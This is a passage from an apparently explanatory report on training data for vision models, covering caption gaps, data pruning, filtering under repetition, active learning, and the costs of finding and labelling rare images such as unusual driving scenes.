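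Later evidence is mixed. Networks that Wang and colleagues trained on text in many languages scored lower on ImageNet than comparable networks trained on English alone. The researchers attributed this partly to the language mix, which fits the idea of dilution. But the same variety improved results on images from other parts of the world. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Nguyen et al. in which translating non-English captions into English and adding them to the training data improved image classification. Whether a new source helps therefore depends on the test or use the team has in mind.

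### Gaps in the annotations

Coverage can also fail when a dataset has the right images but their captions leave out the relevant details. Kamath and colleagues studied what people omit from captions. Someone who posts a photograph of a cat and a dog writes "a cat and a dog", without mentioning which is on the left or that there are no parrots. The researchers estimate that only about 0.1% of the captions in LAION describe where things are in relation to each other, while 3.2% contain the word "black".

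Thirty-two networks trained on 80 million to 2 billion LAION image-caption pairs did little better than chance on questions about position with four possible answers, and more data didn't help. Counting improved with scale, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing. Adding captions from other languages didn't help, presumably because people leave out obvious details in every language.

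The paper's title overstates this a little. The researchers acknowledge that such trends might not hold at much larger scales, and several commercial models from 2024 scored above 90% on the same questions about position. The companies that made them don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the high scores came from more data or from targeted examples.

Changing the instructions to annotators was inexpensive and had a large effect. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under the original COCO instructions, 2% of the captions mentioned something absent from the picture, and 2% mentioned what happened before or after the moment shown. When the instructions asked for these things, the figures were 52% and 44%. Asking for longer captions without saying what to include mostly produced more of what people already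 wrote.

To check that the extra content would help a model, the researchers adapted an open model that had scored 49.8% on a counting test. Training it further on 26,000 ordinary examples, 7% of which involved counting, raised the score to 50.7%. A training set of the same size with 39% counting examples raised it to 54.4%, so the difference came from what the annotations covered. The gain is modest, and the counting examples came from an existing dataset rather than from the new instructions.

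## Can a smaller, selected dataset beat a larger one?

In the counting test, Kamath and colleagues compared two training sets of the same size. Some advocates of data quality go further and say that a small, well-chosen dataset can replace a large one. They may mean that a selected subset matches the full set, beats a random subset of the same size, or beats the full set. These claims need different evidence, but people often cite a result for one in support of another.

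Suppose a million street images show 100,000 scenes, with ten nearly identical images of each, and a model learns nothing from the nine extra copies. Suppose also that the reducible error is proportional to the number of distinct scenes raised to the power −0.3. Keeping one image of each scene would cut the dataset to a tenth of its size without raising the error. A random tenth would include several images of some scenes and none of others. It would cover only about 65,000 scenes, so its reducible error would be 14% higher. The selected subset beats the random one but can't beat the full set, because the extra copies did no harm.

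If all million images showed different scenes, training on a random tenth of them would leave about twice the reducible error. How much a team can safely drop therefore depends on how redundant the images are. A subset can beat the full set only if the dropped images were harmful, perhaps because they were mislabeled, or if training on the full set was handicapped, for example by too little computing time.

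Data pruning means dropping training examples according to a score. Most of these scores depend on the labels, so pruning happens after annotation and saves only computing time. To save annotation, a team has to choose the images before people label them.

### Keeping the hard examples

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) made the best-known case for pruning in *Beyond neural scaling laws*. They reasoned that if error falls as slowly as a power law as a dataset grows, most new examples must add almost nothing, so a subset that leaves them out should do much better than a random subset of the same size.

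Ng's scratched-pill example shows why this could work. Among 100 consistently labelled pills, only the accepted pill with the longest scratch and the rejected pill with the shortest help locate the cut-off, which lies between them. These two are also the hardest to classify because they are closest to the cut-off.

Sorscher and colleagues worked out the mathematics for a perceptron, one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses a class by whether the total is positive or negative. One perceptron, the teacher, labels random inputs, and another, the student, has to learn the teacher's rule from them. The pruning takes four steps:

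1. Train a "probe" student on all the examples for a short time.
2. Calculate each example's margin, which is the probe's total for that example, counted as positive if it falls on the side of the correct label. A large margin marks an easy example and a small or negative one marks a hard example.
3. Keep a fraction f of the examples, those with the smallest margins.
4. Train a new student from scratch on the examples that remain.

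Without pruning, the student's error falls in proportion to 1/α, where α is the number of examples per weight. If data was plentiful before pruning, keeping the hardest examples gave a much lower error than a random subset of the same size. If data was scarce, keeping the hardest examples was worse than choosing at random, and the best strategy was to keep the easiest. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary lies, and until the student has learned this, it can't use examples that only refine the boundary.

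The theory also predicts that pruning can beat the power law by making the error fall exponentially, but the exponential fall continues only if the team keeps a smaller and smaller fraction of its examples as the collection grows. If the team always keeps the same fraction of the hardest examples, the error falls exponentially at first but then returns to the 1/α curve. A subset twice as large must therefore come from a collection more than twice as large, which someone still has to gather, and label if the score uses labels.

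The score also has to be very accurate. Sorscher and colleagues measure a probe's inaccuracy by the angle between its weights and the teacher's. With these random inputs, a probe that is 10 degrees off misclassifies 10/180 of the examples, or about 6%. With such a probe and plentiful data, keeping less than 24% of the examples brings no further improvement. At 20 degrees, the probe misclassifies about 11% of the examples and the limit rises to 46%.

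### What pruning achieved on real photographs

The researchers then tested the predictions on neural networks. On CIFAR-10, the best strategy switched from keeping easy examples to keeping hard ones as the starting set grew, as the theory predicted. With large starting sets, the error fell faster than a power law on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The SVHN result depended on the quality of the score, as predicted. The error returned to a power law when the network that scored the images had trained for only 4 passes through the data, but not when it had trained for 40.

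Sorscher and colleagues compared ten scores for choosing which ImageNet images to keep. Most beat random pruning, but only a few let them drop about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. This supports the claim that a subset can match the full set, though the gain over a random subset is modest. On the learning curve that Hestness and colleagues measured for top-five answers, dropping a random 20% of ImageNet would raise an error of 8% to about 8.9%, so a good score lowers the error by about one percentage point at this size. ImageNet may be hard to prune because its makers had already filtered out uninformative pictures.

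One of the best scores needed no labels. A network pretrained without labels turned each image into a list of numbers, and a program used these to group similar images into clusters. Each image's score was its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster. The images closest to a centre were near-repeats of each other, and those farthest away were unusual. This score did about as well as the best label-based one until the researchers had removed 20% to 30% of the images.

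In principle, a team could use it to choose which images to label and save a fifth of the labelling cost. However, every score tended to worsen class imbalance, which lowered accuracy, so the researchers partly rebalanced the classes in all their ImageNet subsets. Rebalancing uses labels, so a team with unlabelled images would have to skip it or estimate the classes some other way.

The savings were much larger when the network had been trained on other images first. After pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, a network fine-tuned on a selected 10% of CIFAR-10 did as well as or better than one fine-tuned on all of it. Pretraining had presumably already covered most of what the network would have learned from the other 90%.

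### Why scores fail when little data remains

In the theory, the largest savings come from keeping a small fraction of a huge collection. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, argue that the scores used to select examples fail in this range, when about 30% of the data or less is kept.

Ranking examples by a score and keeping only the top removes whole regions of the data. If clear daytime scenes are scored as easy, a severe enough cut removes all of them. Collecting more images doesn't help, because the same rule discards new daytime scenes too. But a random subset keeps roughly the same mix as the full dataset, so the error of a model trained on it approaches the best possible as the collection grows.

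Label noise makes this worse. Suppose 1,000 blurry images look alike, with 900 labelled "pedestrian" and 100 labelled "background". A network that has learned the pattern will predict "pedestrian" for all of them, so the 100 images labelled "background" have the largest errors and look hardest. If the team keeps only the hardest tenth, the new network learns that such images show background. In a simulation by Ayed and Hayou, keeping the hardest 20% of examples made the wrong label the most common one in some regions.

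They proved a general version for problems with two classes. If the score uses the labels and some images could reasonably get either label, then when less than some fraction of the data is kept, a flexible enough model does worse with the selected examples than with random ones, even with unlimited data. The proof doesn't give that fraction or the model size required, so the researchers also tested three scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. When they kept less than about 30% of the data, all three generally did worse than random choice, though one came close when they scored the images very early in training.

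This doesn't contradict the results of Sorscher and colleagues. Their teacher model labels every input correctly and no input is ambiguous, so the conditions of the proof don't hold there. On ImageNet, they reported the same accuracy with 80% of the data as with all of it, but 80% is far above the range where the scores fail. Ayed and Hayou also found that pruning could beat the power law on a synthetic problem with clean labels and a simple rule. With more complicated rules or noisy labels, it did badly once little data remained. Real annotation projects are closer to the case with noisy labels.

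Ayed and Hayou suggest choosing some of the examples at random. A team that keeps 20% of its data could choose 18% by score and 2% at random from the other 82%. Each random example then counts about 41 times as much in training, because the random examples have to represent all the images that were not chosen by score. In the simulation, the corrected selection matched a random set two to three times as large, but random choice was still better when only 10% of the data was kept. On the photographs, the correction always improved score-based selection, which could beat random choice with the right proportion of random images, though not always by a significant margin. The best proportion is also hard to find in advance.

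### Small subsets of satellite images

In most of the experiments above, the subset at best matched the full set. The clearest case of a subset doing better comes from the satellite tiles that Barseghyan and colleagues used. A network trained on a random 1.5% of the tiles scored 92.24%, while one trained on the full collection scored 89.12%. Both were shown 200 million images, counting repeats. The subset has about 750,000 tiles, so the network saw each one about 270 times, compared with about four times for each tile in the full collection. Random subsets also gave better results than the full set on several of the study's other collections.

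| Collection | Images | Random subset | Showings | Subset's lead over the full collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxar (satellite) | 51.2 million | 1.5% | 200 million | 3.1 points |
| SATLAS (satellite) | 11.0 million | 6.25% | 300 million | 1.1 points |
| Ego4D (video from head-mounted cameras) | 38.4 million | 6.25% | 400 million | 1.1 points |
| YFCC15M (Flickr photographs) | 14.8 million | 6.25% | 50 million | 1.4 points |
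| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 50% | 20 million | 0.9 points |
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 50% | 100 million | −4.7 points |

The reversal on ImageNet shows how much the answer can depend on the training budget. The ranking also changed on the Flickr photographs, where the full set did best at 100 million showings. Maxar was the only dataset where the smallest subset led at every budget from 50 million to 400 million showings.

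The redundancy of satellite images explains why a small part of Maxar can nearly match the whole. It doesn't explain why the whole did worse, since redundant images should at most waste showings. The network trained on all of Maxar wasn't just learning more slowly, because it lost 1.6 points between 50 million and 400 million showings. Barseghyan and colleagues suggest that the small subsets might leave out some unhelpful images, but a random subset should contain about the same proportion of these as the full set. They say their experiments can't separate the effect of using different images from the effect of showing each image more often.

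The Maxar result is more credible because the small subset also led with a smaller network, a larger network, and a second training method. But the researchers ran each training only once and used the same settings for every subset size. The lead was also much smaller under the study's other scoring method.

At 50 million showings, carefully selected subsets of the tiles beat the full collection but scored about the same as a random subset. The full collection scored 90.15% and the random subset 92.02%. A subset that a program balanced across groups of similar tiles scored 91.87%, one without near-duplicates 92.02%, and one chosen for image quality 92.16%. At 100 million showings, the random subset still beat the full collection, but the balanced subset and the one without near-duplicates fell slightly below it.

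### The best filter depends on the training budget

The budget matters in a similar way for web images with captions, but here the filters do remove bad data. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) started with 128 million image-text pairs from the web and applied the filter that LAION's makers used, which keeps a pair only if CLIP's score for the match between picture and text is above 0.28. This left about 10% of the pairs. The researchers trained some networks on the filtered pairs and others on the unfiltered ones, and tested them on 18 tasks.

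When the network was shown 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filtered data gave better results by 7.5 percentage points on average. This advantage shrank as training got longer, and beyond about 450 million showings the unfiltered data was better. By then, the network had seen each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair only three or four times. The best cut-off for filtering also depended on the length of training. With 32 million showings, keeping the top 10% to 20% of pairs worked best and keeping 40% worked worst, but with 640 million the order reversed.

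Goyal and colleagues explain this with a modified power law. They assume that the exponent c for a group of images shrinks each time the network sees them again:

c after k repeats = c × (1/2)^(k/τ)

τ is the number of repeats that halves the exponent c. If c starts at 0.3 and τ is 10, then after ten repeats c is 0.15, and doubling the data removes 10% of the reducible error instead of 19%. At some point, the network learns more from a new mediocre pair than from seeing a good one again. The researchers estimated c and τ separately for groups of pairs of different quality, and used these estimates to predict which combination of groups would do best at each budget, without training on the combinations.

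The crossover at 450 million applies to a starting set of 128 million pairs. Goyal and colleagues expect that with a larger set, it might take many more repeats before unfiltered data does better, because training compares each pair with others, and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the set's size. The result also matters less for a team that pays for labels, because its dataset is usually small enough to train on until accuracy stops improving. The mediocre images are then worth keeping unless they do harm.

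The same trade-off applies to language models on a larger scale. They learn by predicting the next word, so nobody has to annotate the text, but developers still choose which text to keep and how often to repeat it. Muennighoff et al. (2023), cited by Goyal and colleagues, found that repeated text is nearly as useful as new text for up to four passes, and that further passes add almost nothing. Lovelace et al. (2026), discussed by Barseghyan and colleagues, suggest that repetition can also make a language model worse. A developer who filters very strictly therefore runs out of useful text sooner.

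### Can a quality score pick the right images?

Some evidence suggests that it is hard to pick a subset that beats a random one. In *X-Factor*, Couch, Li and colleagues (2025) made 2,500 subsets of the handwritten digits in MNIST, with 100 to 10,000 images each and equal numbers of every digit, and trained ten kinds of model on each subset. Among the random subsets, subset size and the kind of model generally explained more than 98% of the variation in performance, so one random subset was about as good as another of the same size. Subsets selected by how much their images differed, pixel by pixel, rarely beat the best random ones.

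This is weak evidence against selection. Couch and colleagues wanted subsets that varied widely in quality, including bad ones, so they applied each rule in both directions. They also compared the selected subsets with the best of 100 random ones, which is a harder test than comparing them with the average one. Their main finding is more useful to a team that prunes its data. A subset that worked well for one kind of model tended to work well for the others, so a team could keep using a good subset after changing models.

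In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of score, quality ratings assigned by models. They combined more than 200 public datasets into 24 million examples for training models that answer questions about images. Other models then rated every question and answer from 1 to 5 on formatting, relevance, whether the question depends on the image, and how well the image fits the question. Removing low-rated examples generally didn't improve the trained model, and training on the full dataset gave better results than training on subsets filtered by all four ratings together.

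The ratings suggest two reasons why selecting data by them did not help. There was little bad data to remove, as 97% of the questions and answers got a 4 or 5 for formatting and more than 85% did for relevance. Low ratings also tended to be more common for certain kinds of task. Mathematics questions scored below average on all four ratings, so a strict cut-off would remove many of them, much as CLIP's filter removed images from less familiar cultures. Wiedmann and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own simple ratings, and cite other studies in which more elaborate selection did help.

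Larger collections usually did better, but not always, when the researchers compared FineVision with three older collections. Models trained on FineVision's 24.3 million examples averaged 49.6% across 11 tests, compared with 44.6% for the next largest collection, which has 7.1 million. But the smallest, with 1.8 million examples, scored 38.9% and beat one with 3.9 million, which scored 35.9%. The smaller of these two covered a wider range of images by the researchers' measures.

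The DatologyAI team (2026), in *20/20 Vision Language Models*, reports much larger gains for the same kind of model. The team curated about 10 million examples from a public collection with its own process, then trained models on the curated and original data using the same amount of computing. Curation raised the average score of a model with about two billion parameters by 11.7 percentage points across 20 tests. DatologyAI is a data-curation company testing its own product, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

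The headline number also mixes different effects. Scores rose by an average of 15.4 points on the 11 tests whose kind of task the team had shaped its data around, and by 7.2 points on the other nine. In four of the 11, the model has to locate an object that a phrase describes. Those four gained about 34 points on average, while the other seven gained 4.8. Without the four, the average gain across the remaining 16 tests is about six points.

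A six-point improvement with equal computing is still large, and it appeared on tests the team had not used to design the data. But besides removing duplicates, filtering and changing the mix, the team added synthetic examples, some made for specific skills, so the results don't show how much of the gain selection alone would have achieved. The large gains in locating objects look more like an effect of coverage, because the team made training data for particular tasks.

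### Choosing images before anyone labels them

Active learning selects images before they are labelled, which can save annotation money. A team labels a small random set and trains a model on it. The model then scores the unlabelled images, people label the ones with the highest scores, and the team trains again. The team repeats this until the budget runs out.

The most common scores measure uncertainty. Margin sampling picks the images where the model's two most likely classes have the closest probabilities. Entropy sampling picks those with the largest value of −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each class. This value is 0.69 if the model gives two classes 50% each and 0.33 if it gives them 90% and 10%. Other methods select for diversity, choosing images unlike those the team has already labelled.

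The pill example shows how much labeling this can save in the best case. An inspector who labels random pills needs about 100 to find the cut-off to within 1% of the range of scratch lengths. One who always labels a pill from the middle of the remaining range halves that range each time and needs only seven. The method reduces only the number of labels, because the factory still needs enough pills to find one near each length.

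Real gains are smaller. One of the better results comes from designing the rubber channels that guide a car's window glass, an engineering problem that doesn't involve photographs. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) reports that a model trained on 15,000 chosen examples reached an R² (the share of variation a model explains) of 0.96, which took 30,000 examples when they were chosen at random. But the gain depended on the measure. With about 76,000 chosen examples, the model had a higher R² than with 60,000 random ones, but its average error was 25% larger.

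Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, compared active learning with data augmentation (training on altered copies of the labelled images) and pretraining as ways to train on photographs with few labels. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of indoor and outdoor scenes, labelled 500 images per round, and ran every experiment 20 times. Active learning improved accuracy by 1% to 4% over choosing images at random, averaged over the rounds. Augmentation and pretraining improved it by up to 60%.

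When they combined all three, methods based on uncertainty still beat random selection by a small but statistically significant amount, while methods based only on diversity didn't do so consistently. The researchers recommend active learning only for gaining the last few points of accuracy, after a team has used the cheaper methods.

A small gain in accuracy can still save a fair number of labels. If a model trained on random images is 70% accurate, a 2% relative improvement brings it to 71.4%. With c = 0.3 and no floor, random labelling would need about 17% more images to match that. But the team has to train a new model in every round, which means 20 models for 10,000 labels. The saving probably isn't worth the extra training for quick class labels, but it could be for scans that a specialist has to outline by hand.

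These datasets may also make active learning look weaker than it is. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so a random sample already covers the classes evenly. The pool of driving clips that Dimlioglu and colleagues used was uneven and repetitive, and selection cut the number of clips needed by more than 80%.

### Why evaluations of active learning disagree

Part of the dispute is about the random baseline. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of methods for ecologists, cites a finding that results from random choice differ by up to 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings. That is several times the gain Werner and colleagues measured, so a new method can appear better because its developers ran a weak baseline or ran it only once. The review also lists conditions in which active learning does no better than random choice, or does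 worse, including too few starting labels for the model's scores to mean much, very large batches, and distribution shift.

Some ways of choosing at random are also more sensible than others. In *nnActive*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) studied three-dimensional medical scans, in which people have to outline organs and tumours. Most of a scan is background, so random blocks often contain nothing of interest. The researchers therefore added a random method that ensures a set share of the blocks contains a randomly chosen organ or tumour type. They compared the random methods with eight scoring methods on four datasets and three label budgets, in more than 7,500 training runs.

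Every active learning method beat plain random selection, but none reliably beat random selection that favored the relevant parts of the scan. Much of the methods' gain therefore seems to come from finding those parts, which a person can do with a quick look. This is a kind of coverage, and it doesn't require estimates of a model's uncertainty.

*Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) narrowed this gap with a version of entropy sampling that changes the scores slightly at random and picks blocks from several groups instead of only from the top of the list. On average over 24 settings of the same benchmark, it beat both plain and smarter random choice. The random method that aims two thirds of its blocks at organs and tumours still won about 20% of the comparisons. The added randomness resembles the correction that Ayed and Hayou proposed for pruning, and probably helps for the same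 reason, since a strict ranking tends to pick similar blocks.

Counting labels can also exaggerate the savings. Lüth and colleagues point out that a block of pure background takes almost no time to annotate, while a block with several organs takes a long time. Most studies count both as the same amount of labelling. Entropy sampling had the best overall accuracy in their tests, but it probably also chose the blocks that took the most work to annotate.

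A team can't easily find out in advance whether active learning would help on its own images. To compare two methods fairly, it would have to label a separate set of images for each, which would cost more than the better method could save. Lüth and colleagues call this the "validation paradox". Teams therefore have to rely on results from other people's datasets, so it matters whether a method wins on many of them.

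## What does it cost to find and label the images that are missing?

Active learning picks from images that a team already has. Filling a gap in coverage often means getting images that nobody has found or taken yet. A team has to notice the gap, capture or search for examples, label them, check the labels and retrain the model. Some of these costs grow with the number of images, and others come once per round of collection:

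cost of a round = F + n × (s/p + L)

F is the fixed cost of the round, and n is the number of images the team wants. Looking at one frame costs s, and a share p of the frames shows the missing situation, so finding one example costs s/p on average. Labelling and checking one image costs L.

### Costs that come once per round

The cost of noticing a gap is mostly fixed. According to *Causal Scene BERT* (Resnick, Litany and colleagues, 2022), developers of self-driving cars usually wait for failures, then have experts review them and group those that seem to share a cause. The team also needs labelled test images of each suspected group, which are as hard to find as the training images. If a detector misses a fifth of cyclists at night, 100 test images of such cyclists are enough to estimate that rate to within about eight percentage points, and 1,000 to within about 2.5.

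Getting people and equipment ready is another fixed cost. Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, point out that every period of collecting driving data requires managing a fleet of drivers. In hospitals, the difficulty is getting experts to come back for more labelling. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, trained a detector for signs of diabetic eye disease at a hospital in Seoul. They chose rounds of 50 images to suit what two ophthalmologists could label alongside their clinical work, and eight rounds took the training set from 81 images to 481.

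The early rounds also showed that a weak model is a poor guide to which images are missing. After the first round, a detector trained on randomly chosen images had a mean average precision of 0.25, compared with 0.12 to 0.18 for three methods that used the model to choose images. The scores varied a lot between runs, but the model-based methods caught up only in later rounds.

Retraining takes computing time, which often depends little on how many images the team has added. Resnick and colleagues trained every detector for the same number of steps, which took eight to nine hours on four graphics processors whether they had added 250 images or thousands. *Automated segmentation of thoracic aortic lumen and vessel wall* describes a network that outlines the aorta in three-dimensional scans. Training all its versions took 331 hours on one processor, or about two weeks.

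Fixed costs make each image more expensive in a small round. If the fixed cost F is $10,000, it adds $200 per image in a round of 50, but only $10 in a round of 1,000.

### How long labelling takes

Labelling and checking costs grow with the number of images, and the time per image ranges from seconds to a working day. The best record for everyday photographs comes from *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014), in which paid online workers labelled 2.5 million objects in three stages. Naming the kinds of object in each picture took about 20,000 hours, marking every object took about 10,000, and outlining took over 22 hours per 1,000 objects, or some 55,000 hours. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) converts these figures to 28.8, 14.4 and 79.2 seconds per object. More than a third of the time went on finding and naming objects, in pictures that the team had already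 chosen. The totals leave out the time that three to five workers spent judging each outline, and the time spent on a training test that only about one worker in three passed.

Some labels are faster to make than outlines. The 2021 paper proposes drawing a box around the object, then asking whether each of ten random points inside the box lies on the object. The ten answers take nine seconds, compared with 79 for an outline.

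For street scenes, the task is usually to outline everything in view, including the road and the sky. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) report in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* that this took more than an hour and a half per image, including quality control. They also had 20,000 images labelled roughly, in under seven minutes each. The rough labels covered 68% of the pixels, compared with 97% for the careful ones, and mostly left out the edges of objects. Of the pixels they covered, 97% matched the careful labels. A team can therefore label about thirteen images roughly in the time it takes to label one carefully. *Urban Scene Semantic Segmentation with Low-Cost Coarse Annotation* (2022) gives a similar ratio for another set of driving images, 75 minutes to seven, though this is based on timing only ten images of each kind.

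Bad weather and darkness make labelling much slower. *MUSES* (2024) recorded street scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night, and labelling 2,500 images took 11,827 hours, an average of 4.7 hours each. The hardest image took 8 hours and 40 minutes. Nearly half of the total time went on having a second annotator check the first one's work for mistakes.

Annotators labelled each image in two stages, and in the second they could also use video and laser-scanner data to identify things they couldn't make out in the picture. A network trained only on first-stage labels scored 3.3 points lower on *MUSES* (in intersection over union, averaged over the classes) than one trained on the final labels. On the clear-weather images of Cityscapes, the two networks did about equally well. The second stage took about half of the labelling time, so the same hours could have produced first-stage labels for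 roughly twice as many images, but the experiment didn't test whether that would have helped more.

Labelling can be much faster when consecutive frames show the same scene. *KITTI-360* (2021) labelled stretches of street in three dimensions instead of frame by frame. A stretch of about 240 frames took three hours, or 45 seconds per frame. But the frames repeat one another, so each one adds little to the range of scenes covered.

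Medical images need expert labelers, and labeling times vary just as widely. For lung scans, *On the construction of a large-scale database* reports an average of 3.5 minutes per patient to outline areas with poor blood flow. The median was 1.7 minutes, so a few difficult cases took much of the time. The project recruited eight trainee specialists and lost five because of unsatisfactory outlines or scheduling conflicts. Three-dimensional scans take longer because an expert has to outline the same organ in many slices. Li, Yuille and Zhou (2025), in *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?*, assembled 9,262 such scans with 25 organs and other structures outlined in each. If each outline took half an hour to draw by hand, the set would take one person about 58 years of full-time work. Their ten radiologists instead corrected outlines drawn by a program.

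| Task | Time per item |
|---|---|
| Judging the view in a webcam frame of Mount Fuji | about 8 seconds |
| Finding and naming one object in a photograph | 43 seconds |
| Outlining that object | 79 seconds |
| Outlining a slab of brain tissue in a photograph | 3.5 minutes |
| Rough outlines of a street scene | under 7 minutes |
| Careful outlines of a street scene, with checking | over 1.5 hours |
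| Careful outlines of a street scene in bad weather or at night, with checking | 3 to 8.7 hours |
| Outlining the main artery in a three-dimensional scan | about 2 hours |

The time for brain tissue comes from *A public generalizable AI tool for automated segmentation*, which timed annotators on 20 photographs.

Lucas and colleagues assume 15 to 40 seconds per outlined object in their planning example. At that rate, outlining ten cars in each of 100,000 driving images would take 170 to 460 days of round-the-clock work, or two to five and a half years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. At COCO's speed, it would take that person eleven years. These estimates cover only the cars.

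These projects published hours rather than prices. Hours are a safer basis for a budget because online workers and radiologists earn very different wages. The examples below assume $15 an hour.

### What rarity adds

If a situation appears in a share p of frames, a person has to look through about 1/p frames to find one example. Suppose a team wants 1,000 images of something that appears in one frame in 10,000, and looking at a frame costs one cent. The team has to screen about 10 million frames, at a cost of $100,000. If each of the 1,000 images contains ten objects that take 15 to 40 seconds each to label, labelling them takes 42 to 111 hours and costs about $600 to $1,700 at $15 an hour. Even at the Cityscapes rate of an hour and a half per image, the labels would cost $22,500, less than a quarter of the cost of the search.

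If a program ranks the frames so that one in every 100 it shows people is a hit, they need to look at only 100,000 frames, and the search costs $1,000. The table assumes that labelling an image takes four minutes and costs $1.

| Frames screened per hit | Frames screened for 1,000 examples | Search cost | Cost per labelled example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 million | $100,000 | $101 |
| 2,500 | 2.5 million | $25,000 | $26 |
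| 1,000 | 1 million | $10,000 | $11 |
| 100 | 100,000 | $1,000 | $2 |

A random image costs about $1, since it needs only a label. In the earlier day-and-night example, a night image was worth buying at up to 26 times that price, or about $26. At that value, a search that finds one useful image in every 100 frames would be well worth the money, but a search that finds one in 10,000 would not. Images that rare would be worth less than $26 each to a model's average accuracy, though they could be worth more if mistakes on them are dangerous.

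One cent per frame is also a low estimate. At $15 an hour, it pays for 2.4 seconds of work, which is enough to spot a fire engine but not a distant pedestrian on crutches.

If a rare truck stays in view for 50 frames, 1,000 frames of such trucks may show only 20 different ones. Looking at one frame in 50 avoids paying for repeats, but finding 1,000 different trucks then requires searching 50 times as much video as collecting 1,000 truck frames.

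### How well programs search

For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), most of them from Mercedes-Benz, had annotators check every one of 423,798 real driving images from 11 existing datasets for 90 rare kinds of object and scene, such as loose animals, wheelchairs and snow. The work took eight months. Annotators spent more than a minute per image on average, and the annotation company reviewed each image at least twice.

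Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images whose labels are public. A team that wanted just one of these classes and searched as carefully would spend at least 23 hours, or about $345, on each image it found. Searching for 90 classes in one pass spreads that cost, so listing every known gap before the search starts saves money.

The researchers then tested whether existing models could do the search. Each model received a short description or a few example pictures of the class, and ranked all the test images by how well they matched. The best model had a mean average precision of 14.27%, where 100% means that every relevant image is at the top of the list. Descriptions worked better than example pictures, for which the best score was 8.31%. Extra training on the new labels raised another model's score from 9.14% to 12.06%.

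Even with these scores, search helps a team that needs only some of the examples. If a class has 100 relevant images in the pool, the best model's top 100 results contain about 18 of them on average. The team therefore finds one relevant image in fewer than six frames, compared with the one in 100 assumed above. The other 82 are further down the list, so the pool must contain several times as many examples as the team wants. Checking more frames by eye is expensive, but recording and storing more of them may be cheap for a company whose cars are on the road anyway. Results also vary widely between classes, and the same model scored only 4% on unusual traffic signs.

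A program that searches for images may miss the ones that matter most. Embacher and colleagues warn that when a team preselects scenes automatically, challenging examples can drop out and nobody sees them again. A model that can't recognise an overturned trailer probably won't find pictures of one either. Checking a small random sample of the rejected frames would show roughly how much the search misses.

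### Searching what a fleet has recorded

Embacher and colleagues consider it infeasible to collect images from customers' cars without a filter that recognises the wanted scenes. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe using such a filter to search Waymo's driving logs for unusual situations, such as debris on the road or another vehicle cutting in. Their programs combined a model that reads images and text with hand-written rules based on the objects and movements that Waymo's software had already recorded.

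The filter kept 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles of driving, or 0.1%. Reviewers then kept about 30% of those miles, or 0.03% of the original distance. They watched about three miles for each useful mile, and would have watched about 3,100 without the filter. At 25 miles an hour, the filter saved them more than 250,000 hours of viewing.

Xu and colleagues say such scenes occur 0.03% of the time, but that figure counts only the scenes that the filter caught, so the true share could be higher. A filter that relies on the car's own perception will tend to miss objects that the car failed to detect. The method also needs a fleet. If someone had to drive those miles just to find these scenes, at even $1 a mile, each useful mile would cost about $3,100.

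### Going out to capture the missing images

A team that knows which images it lacks can sometimes stage them. In the robot study described earlier, four people recorded enough demonstrations of a new task in one afternoon. Staging works well when the situation is harmless and people can repeat it with objects at hand.

Street scenes are harder to stage. The nearest documented case is *MUSES*, which used a car fitted with waterproof sensors to record in real bad weather, so the conditions were chosen but the traffic was not. This makes images of bad weather and darkness easy to find, because nearly every frame recorded in snow shows snow. Rare objects and events, such as a child running into the road, are still hard to find because they are as unusual in snow as in sunshine. Labelling then becomes the main expense, and at the assumed wage the 11,827 hours would have cost about $177,000, or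 $71 per image.

Staged scenes also contain only what the team thought to include. If a team pushes a child-sized dummy into the road 500 times on a test track, it gets 500 images of the same dummy on the same track. The robot team avoided this repetition by changing the place and the object.

The standard datasets mostly avoid the problem by leaving out images that are hard to collect. Cityscapes deliberately includes no heavy rain or snow and excludes the rarest classes from its benchmark, and COCO dropped categories for which it was hard to get 5,000 examples. That kept costs down, but a detector trained on these datasets doesn't learn what is missing from them.

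### Simulating the scenes a detector gets wrong

In a simulator, a rare scene costs no more than a common one, and the labels are free because the program already has every object's position. Resnick and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, to find the kinds of scene a detector handles badly before it fails on the road.

Researchers trained a detector on 10,000 random simulated images, then changed 10,000 other scenes, one detail at a time. A second network, which had learned what ordinary scenes look like, proposed each change, such as replacing a car with a bicycle, turning a vehicle around or altering the weather. The simulator drew the new scene, and the researchers compared the detector's scores on the two versions, on a scale from 0 to 1. They treated a kind of change as a likely weak spot if it often moved the score by 0.2 or more. Swaps involving one model of bicycle did so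 24% of the time, compared with 1% for swaps involving a Mercedes.

To test these suspicions, they built a separate test set for each group. The detector did badly on bicycles, as predicted, but well on dark, cloudy scenes, which the method had ranked among the hardest. A team should therefore confirm a suspected gap before paying to fill it.

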